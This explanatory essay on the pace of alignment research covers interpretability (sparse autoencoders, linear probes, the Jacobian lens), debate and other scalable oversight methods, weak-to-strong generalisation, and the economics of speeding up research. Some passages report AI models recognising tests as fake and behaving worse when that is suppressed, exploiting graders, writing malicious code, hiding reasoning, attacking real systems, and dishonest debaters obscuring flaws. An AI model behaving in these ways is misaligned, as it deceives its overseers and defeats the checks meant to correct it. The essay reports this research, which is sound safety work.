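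The competing method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation and then adds up the weighted activations. The team scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompt and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

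The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, that a few meaningful features would generalise better than a probe using everything. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The failure was partly because the autoencoder discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the probe's performance fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and by 0.0018 on familiar ones. With the improved autoencoder, performance on unfamiliar prompts still fell by 0.039.

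A separate group had a similar experience. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers, who wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these were the wrong tests. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what someone already knows to look for, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues used their autoencoder to discover that a feature for question marks separated the two halves of their training data, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe they were comparing with the autoencoder.

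Some other evidence favours sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers found that the method had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, where signs of misuse may be scattered through a long prompt. "Harmful intent" also may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it.

The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that sparse autoencoders find important problems that simpler methods miss. The separate group had found the same kind of fault in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders would remain useful for exploring models but were unlikely to transform the field, and they moved most of their effort to other work.

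More money had let researchers apply the method quickly, but they still did not know how well it worked. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes tens of millions of dollars entering the field after the 2023 result. Teams that mapped the same model then got different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any faintly religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Researchers needed no new ideas to compare the method with simple ones, and doing so earlier would have exposed some of these problems.

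### Was superposition the obstacle?

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misunderstood the problem from the beginning. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. He thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes, and that the network's last layer was hard to read because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools. In image models with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

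He similarly claims that a neuron in a language model may seem to mix unrelated things because it has branched out from one concept. His example is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The 2023 figure was 1.7 per cent, but it counted neurons whose behaviour a short explanation could predict, which is a different test. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, also warns against reading the figures as a like-for-like improvement.

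Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since a neuron that is harmless alone might do something dangerous in combination with others.

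In November, the technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a language model needs for each word. Keeping only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the specialised parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher, then applied the test to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining a single word takes more work as models grow.

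It's too early to say who is right, but if Cammarata is, some of the time researchers spent getting around superposition was unnecessary, and better tools and more patient study of neurons might have avoided it. Soares expected fields to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and this may be an example. But he also expected a new generation to correct them, and this challenge came after six and a half years from someone who had helped establish the idea. Cammarata had help from modern AI tools, which were not available in 2020.

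### Forecasts and the goal for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He compared it to a medical scan that would detect faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was reliable enough to diagnose them.

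Anthropic set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even the end of that year is only 32 months after the essay, while the optimistic end of Amodei's forecast is 60 months. The goal is easier than what he forecast in one respect, since a method could detect most problems without diagnosing all of them.

Anthropic soon began using interpretability in its assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that had changed during the later stages of training. Some represented fake or suspicious situations, which suggested that the model could tell when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model behaved worse in some tests. This counts as use in a release decision, although outsiders can't tell how much it affected the decision.

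In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a simpler tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They estimated how a small change to a model's activations at each layer would affect the words it produces, immediately or later in the text, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. They could then turn the activations at any point into a list of words the model was disposed to say, even if it never said them.

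Researchers tried this "Jacobian lens" on two models that had been trained to misbehave. The words it listed included "reward" and "bias" for a model that exploited its grader, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that wrote malicious code. The lens also showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented some of its tests as "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

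These are the right kind of tests for reliability because the researchers knew what was wrong with the two trained models. But two successes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

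By December 2026, 20 months after Amodei's essay, nobody had shown that interpretability could reliably detect most problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms inside models. The team now favoured work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't mention and finding out why they misbehaved.

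The change makes it more likely that interpretability will be useful by the end of 2027, but it is weak evidence about whether interpretability will be reliable. Lindsey says one reason for the change is growing need. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people could learn less from what it wrote. The team had also been investigating cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems. Interpretability has to improve just to make up for what people can no longer learn by reading a model's output.

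### Months to each stage

The table counts from March 2020, when Olah and colleagues published the circuits programme, and from September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed sparse coding as one way to separate mixed concepts. Counting from Olah's first attempts in 2018 would add about two years to the longer series.

| Stage | Circuits programme: date | Months since March 2020 | Sparse autoencoders: date | Months since September 2022 |
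|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea stated | March 2020 | 0 | September 2022 | 0 |
| First demonstration | March 2020, on an image model | 0 | October 2023 | 13 |
| Working on a frontier model | May 2024 | 50 | May 2024 | 20 |
| Used in a release decision | September 2025 | 66 | September 2025 | 36 |
| Shown reliable | Not by December 2026 | More than 81 | Not by December 2026 | More than 51 |

The date for a frontier model is generous, because Claude 3 Sonnet was not Anthropic's largest model at the time. Both series also depend heavily on one company, which publishes more of this work than its rivals. Another developer might have used similar methods earlier without saying so.

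The circuits programme took 66 months to inform a release decision, and 43 of those months passed before sparse autoencoders worked on even a tiny language model. Researchers spent much of those 43 months recognising which problem mattered and finding a tool that already existed, and for most of that time only a few people were looking. The minimum time needed to do these steps in sequence was therefore probably well under 66 months.

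Interpretability may take longer to go from being used to being reliable. If Amodei's forecast of 2030 to 2035 is right, that step will take 55 to 115 months from September 2025, and the 50% time horizon will keep growing in the meantime.

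## How long have scalable oversight experiments taken?

Debate is the scalable oversight method that researchers have tested most. It took 69 months to go from a proposal to an experiment in which it worked with frontier language models, and there is no documented case of a developer using it in production. Learning from human preferences, a simpler method, reached products in 55 months. It solves an easier problem, because it only needs people to recognise a good answer.

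### From preferences to debate

*The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the scalable oversight problem to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and others published in June 2016. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and others showed that a network could learn a goal from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody could have demonstrated by controlling its joints.

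This works only if people can tell which clip is better. In 2018 researchers proposed three methods for tasks where people can't judge which output is better. Debate, from May, has two models argue in front of a judge. Iterated amplification, from October, splits a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer those, and uses the combined answers to train a better model. Recursive reward modelling, from November, gives human judges AI assistants trained on easier tasks in earlier rounds of the same process.

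The three have much in common. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate was closely related to amplification. Debate has had by far the most experiments, so its history is the best evidence of how long this kind of research takes.

### How a debate helps a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI agents. Both see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

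Suppose two agents debate where to go on holiday in front of a judge. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare every destination. An agent that recommended a poor destination would lose as soon as its opponent named a better one.

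All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, agents that play well should learn to be honest, even about subjects the judge knows little about.

Counting prime numbers illustrates how much a judge could gain from debate. Suppose an agent claims to know how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. It must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one round.

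In computer science terms, a judge who can only check finished answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge could handle every problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a far larger class. It covers anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues meant this as an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which later caused problems.

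"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which two competing agents chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The task was an easy one because the agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their colour. Debates in ordinary language were not yet feasible because the dialogue models of 2018 were far from human performance.

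### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

While they waited for better models, researchers used people as debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, looked for rules that would let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. Dishonest debaters found ways around the early rules, and the team found remedies. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient, so the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the argument had continued.

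Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which later papers date to 2020, describes a trick that had no remedy, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater starts from a false answer and picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Repeating this many times produces a long argument with some false steps, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake either.

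If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. Barnes and Christiano found they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long and fragile.

They give a simpler example from cryptography. The question is whether a certain very large number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a known test to show that it does. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but nobody knows how to work out which in a reasonable time.

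The 2018 proof avoids this difficulty because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with real debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

In 2023 theorists proposed a version of debate that honest debaters can always win, but only by writing out their whole argument, which gives up most of the advantage of a short debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep debates short. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither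 debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw.

However, the method rejects some good arguments, because a prover can win only with an argument that still holds if the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.

It took about five years to get from discovering the problem to a partial solution on paper. The work didn't require a better model or a faster chip, so it is a fairly good example of a delay caused by a missing idea. But very few people were working on the theory of debate, and Irving was an author of both the 2018 proposal and the 2025 solution, so we can't tell from this case whether a bigger group would have found the idea sooner.

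### What the experiments found

In 2022 Parrish and others tested whether debate helped people answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. People argued for different answers in debates of one or two turns, and other people judged the debates without full access to the passage. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

The same year, Bowman and others tried a simpler method called sandwiching, in which non-experts use an AI model to try to match the performance of experts. Their non-experts could chat with a model that often made mistakes, and they did better than the model alone or people without it. The experiment gave later researchers a way to measure oversight before any model was superhuman, because they could check the non-experts' answers against the experts'.

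Michael and others returned to QuALITY in 2023 with longer debates, in which the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. The researchers also introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

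The consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence. But the comparison may overstate debate's advantage, since consultants who could choose their answers would be wrong less often.

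In February 2024, Khan and others got frontier language models to debate well. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says human judges also gave fairly accurate estimates of their own confidence.

These results all involved a hidden passage, so the judges might have benefited mainly from seeing useful quotations. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, without hiding information from the judge. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it didn't consistently do better than having the judge answer the question alone.

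*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A stronger model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two.

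Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. It also reports that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that letting the models reply to each other added nothing measurable. If that holds up, much of debate's value at the time of judging could come from a single critique, which takes less compute and is easier to use.

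Debate seems to help people too, though it is unclear how much. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that human judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate change were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate was most helpful to people who began with mainstream beliefs, but it also moved sceptics towards accurate views.

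In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

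The improvement is large, but the final figure is not much better than a coin toss. Groups did better, with accuracy based on weighted votes rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. In 2025, Engels and others compared four oversight games, including debate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate in that comparison for a given gap in ability, but that every method did worse as the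 supervised system became stronger.

### Which experiments had to wait for better models?

Khan's experiment needed models that could argue coherently about a long text, so it could not have taken place in 2018. Kenton's needed models with a range of abilities, so that a weaker one could judge a stronger one. Even GPT-4 was not enough by itself in 2023, and the success a few months later came partly from better prompts. Researchers therefore had to learn how to use the models as well as wait for them.

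The experiments by Parrish and Michael, by contrast, used human debaters and judges, and Irving and colleagues had asked for such experiments in the original proposal. A larger field could have run them in 2018 or 2019 and learned much sooner that short debates don't help and that every study needs a consultancy baseline. Bowman's experiment falls in between, since it needed a chat model, but not an especially good one.

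Several years of the delay before 2024 were therefore unavoidable for debates between AI models, but researchers could have used the time better, as with sparse autoencoders.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

In December 2023, Burns and others at OpenAI studied what would happen if people used their own flawed judgements to train a model more capable than themselves. Since no such model existed, they used a small model in place of the people and GPT-4 in place of the superhuman model. The small model labelled examples of a task, often wrongly, and GPT-4 learned from those labels.

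The large model usually did better than its supervisor, even though it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. A likely reason is that a large model has already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The true pattern may also be easier for it to learn than the supervisor's errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that the effect grew when training gave more weight to the large model's own predictions, and when a chain of increasingly large models replaced the single step from small to large.

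Burns and others measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student - supervisor)/(ceiling - supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A share of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of one means it performs as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

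The measure has two weaknesses. Nobody could calculate it for a truly superhuman task, because the ceiling requires correct labels. It also doesn't show how big the gap was. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent when the judge saw only its solutions, and at 74.7 per cent when a critic also attacked them. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore recovered 45 per cent of the gap, but this was a gain of only 2.1 percentage points out of 4.7.

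The more important result is that the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer with a critic. Without one, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers could see when accuracy began to fall because they had the correct answers, but a developer using the method on questions without known answers could not.

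This was the first evidence that training with debate reduces this kind of cheating, and it came 99 months after the original proposal. Others can't yet simply adopt the method. In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, whose length impressed the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone takes steps to prevent it. A similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 raised accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

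The two lines of work can also help each other. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers used debates between copies of a strong model to help train the weak supervisor. The method worked better than other oversight techniques in their tests.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, promised it a share of the company's computing power, and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes the team's goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI system that could take over the research. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years.

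The team lasted only ten months, so its record can't show whether four years would have been enough. Its work on weak-to-strong generalisation appeared five months after the announcement, which shows that some research goes quickly when the models already exist and a company lets its researchers use them. The team's end also showed that a research plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the research. Estimates of how long alignment will take should allow for teams breaking up and restarting elsewhere, as Olah's did when it left OpenAI.

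Jan Leike, one of the former team's two leaders, now leads alignment research at Anthropic and is still optimistic about the team's goal of building an AI system that does alignment research. According to Transformer, he doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people.

Other researchers with long experience of the problem disagree about how close it is to being solved. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not align superhuman systems. Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Christiano, the other main author of the debate proposal, is less hopeful than Irving about any particular method. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their November interview (2026, *Paul Christiano*). By December 2026, seven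 months remained until the original deadline.

### Why preference learning reached products sooner

OpenAI began selling access to language models trained on human preferences in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Counting from June 2017, the method took 55 months to reach its first product. Much of that time was also spent waiting for better language models, because there is little use in training a model to follow instructions when it can barely write a paragraph. The two methods differ much more in how soon they went into a product after working on a frontier model. Preference learning did so immediately, while debate still had not almost three years later.

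One reason is that companies had a strong incentive to pay for preference learning, since customers noticed at once that it made models more useful. Debate is meant to improve supervision of answers that people can't check, and customers can't easily see that benefit. Researchers could also test preference learning by asking people which answer they liked, whereas every test of oversight needs an artificial arrangement, such as a hidden passage or a deliberately weak judge.

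Constitutional AI was faster still. In this method, developers write a set of principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers, which replaces much of the human feedback. Anthropic published it in December 2022 and released Claude, a chatbot trained with it, in March 2023. The company already had a capable model, a working system for preference learning and a product to put the method in. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* argues that written principles can work partly because language models learn concepts such as "harmful" from human text, so developers don't have to teach them from scratch.

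Debate is meant for tasks whose results are too hard for people to judge without help, a problem that neither preference learning nor Constitutional AI solves. Irving and colleagues rank these tasks as harder than two other kinds, which preference learning covers: those people can demonstrate, and those they can't do but can still judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly describes one aim of scalable oversight as replacing or extending preference learning for superhuman systems. Constitutional AI saves human effort, but an AI judge can also be fooled, as the falling accuracy in the 2026 mathematics experiment shows.

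Some researchers think the existing methods will be enough. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because AI improves gradually. This argument is reasonable as long as people notice the failures. But scalable oversight is meant to catch the failures they would miss, and gradual improvement doesn't make those easier to see.

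### Months to each stage

The table uses the same five stages as for interpretability, except that the fourth is the release of a product that a developer trained with the method, because these methods are mainly ways of training a model.

| Stage | Debate | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Preference learning | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea stated | 0 (May 2018) | 0 (December 2023) | 0 (June 2017) | 0 (December 2022) |
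| First demonstration | 0, on images | 0 | 0, on simulated robots | 0 |
| Working on a frontier model | 69 (February 2024) | 0 | 55 (January 2022) | 3 (March 2023) |
| Used in a released product | More than 103 | More than 36 | 55 | 3 |
| Shown reliable | More than 103 | More than 36 | More than 114 | More than 48 |

Counting from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would add 23 months to the figures for debate. The entries without an end date run to December 2026 and rely on what companies have published.

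The zeros and the three for the newer methods leave out the slow work that other people had already done. Burns and others could start with GPT-4, and Anthropic could build on five years of preference learning. These figures therefore don't mean that alignment research has become faster in general.

Debate's own record is a better guide. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 58 months after debate was proposed, and it took another 11 months to get debate working with models of that generation. Future work on debate won't repeat the 58-month wait, because capable models now exist. But it took 30 more months to show that training with debate could reduce cheating, and that was on mathematics problems with known answers, with an AI judge. Researchers still have to show that debate works on questions nobody can check, with people as the final judges, and against models that are trying to deceive them.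 They can start on all three now, but the test against deceptive models will mean little until they have a training method that others can use without the critic taking over.

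## How far can money speed up research?

More money would get some of the missing debate experiments done sooner. It would help less with steps that have a minimum length, and each further month saved usually costs more than the last. Economists have studied this increase since the 1960s, mostly in industry, and their work gives a rough idea of what a faster alignment programme would cost.

### The price of finishing sooner

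Economists call the relationship between a project's speed and its cost the time-cost trade-off. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed how this trade-off can arise even when researchers don't get in each other's way. Suppose a team has ten ideas for solving a problem, each with a one in five chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 - 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, whatever order the team tries them in.

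If each idea takes a year and $1 million to try, the team could try all ten at once and have its answer in a year for $10 million. It could also try one a year and stop at the first success, which would usually save a lot of money. The table gives the averages for these two schedules and two in between.

| Ideas tried each year | Longest possible time, years | Average time, years | Average cost, $ million |
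|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two ideas a year instead of one saves about two years and costs half a million dollars. Going from five ideas a year to ten saves four months and costs $3.4 million. The project can't take less than one year, because trying an idea takes that long.

The extra cost of working faster depends on how sure the team wants to be of success. Scherer calculated that running every approach at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods if the team wants a 99 per cent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much if it accepts a 50 per cent chance.

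This simple version assumes that the team learns nothing from a failed attempt. If each failure would improve the next attempt, making all the attempts at once also loses those improvements. Scherer added that teams working at the same time in one organisation tend to stick to the ideas their leaders favour, so ten attempts may test fewer than ten different ideas.

He still thought the expensive schedule was often right, because a large enough benefit justifies the waste. Paying four times as much for an answer is worth it if the alternative is losing control of AI systems. For alignment, it is harder to determine how much of the work money can speed up.

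Evidence from real projects is scarcer, since nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the trade-off between time and cost in 29 product innovations and tried to explain why speed cost more in some than in others. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) cites earlier work by Mansfield and Scherer as evidence that a steady research budget produces more know-how than twice the budget for half the time.

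Speeding up a project can sometimes save money. In 459 oil and gas investment projects between 1997 and 2010, each month of acceleration would have saved about $6.3 million on average. Scherer had allowed that this could happen in very slow projects, where working on several approaches at once can justify specialised equipment or let people share ideas. But an oil company usually knows what it is trying to build, so these projects provide little evidence about research that still lacks its main idea.

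### What a budget can't buy quickly

Dierickx and Cool asked why companies can't match a rival's position just by spending money. They tell a joke about an American who asks an English lord how he got such a beautiful lawn. The American is confident he can manage the soil, seed and mowing, until he learns that he must keep it up for five centuries. As a more practical example, they say that business students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as much of everything except time.

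Know-how has been compared to the water in a bath. Spending is the flow from the tap, which can be turned up at once, while know-how is the water level, which rises only gradually. Some know-how is also lost as knowledge goes out of date, or when a group's members scatter, as happened when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team.

Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, but biologists take longer than five years to train. Universities expanded and researchers applied for more grants. When the budget stopped growing, the new laboratories and students were still there, and a smaller share of applications won funding than before the doubling began. Alignment funders could cause the same problem by paying for rapid hiring with money that might not last.

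Dierickx and Cool note that many assets don't behave like the lawn. They also describe how a competitor can make the ones that do unnecessary. Xerox had an extensive network for servicing its photocopiers. Instead of building its own network, Canon designed copiers that needed less service. AI control has a similar appeal because it doesn't depend on fully understanding a model. Paying for research that avoids a slow step may save more time than paying to speed that step up.

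### When new staff slow a project down

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* says one of his main reasons was that newcomers take time to become productive and somebody has to teach them. *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, adds that coordinating and merging programmers' work gets rapidly harder as their number grows. Going from five programmers to fifty raises the number of pairs who might need to coordinate from 10 to 1,225.

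A hypothetical example shows how training alone can produce the effect. Five programmers have 20 person-months of work left, so they will finish in four months. Their manager hires five more, who each need three months of training that takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. In those three months the team does only 7.5 person-months of work. All ten then share the remaining 12.5, and the project takes 4.25 months instead of four.

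If 40 person-months of work had remained, the original five would have needed eight months and the enlarged team 6.25. With these figures, hiring helps only if the project has more than four and a half months to run. Alignment research probably has more time than a late software project, but by the same calculation, money for new staff buys less the longer funders wait.

Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification". A critic in Communications of the ACM (2019) thinks it describes bad management and that a competent manager can often expand a team successfully, but accepts that 36 people could not do in a month what three developers would do in a year. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, a study by the software-estimation company QSM of its own database, found that large teams did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff helped somewhat on smaller projects,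 but the advantage disappeared by about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, extra staff affected quality and cost more than schedule. Lower quality would be a serious problem in alignment, where people may not notice a flawed result until they have relied on it.

### How much duplicated effort costs

More often, extra people do help, but by less than their numbers suggest. Economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace to work by Charles Jones in 1995. With L for the number of researchers, it reads:

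(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(-β)L^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly repeat one another's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes".

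For a fixed research goal, β doesn't affect how a small team compares with a large one, because both have to make the same progress. The time needed is proportional to 1/L^λ, so finishing in a fifth of the time takes 5^(1/λ) times as many researchers. The next table applies this to a programme that would take its present staff five years.

| λ | Staff needed to finish in 2.5 years | Staff needed to finish in one year | Total labour for the one-year version |
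|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 5 times | The same |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 25 times | 5 times |
| 0.39 | 5.9 times | 62 times | 12 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 3,125 times | 625 times |

Small differences in λ matter a great deal, and published estimates span nearly the whole range in the table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in its forecasts and notes that Bloom and others assumed 1 in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies with estimates from 0.1 to 0.85. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many estimates and found an average of about 0.2. The average was higher among studies that measured research by labour rather than by other inputs, and they found some sign that journals favour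 certain results.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with heavy duplication or with none. The estimate is so uncertain because the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together steadily, which meant that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations and barely showed that research affected productivity at all.

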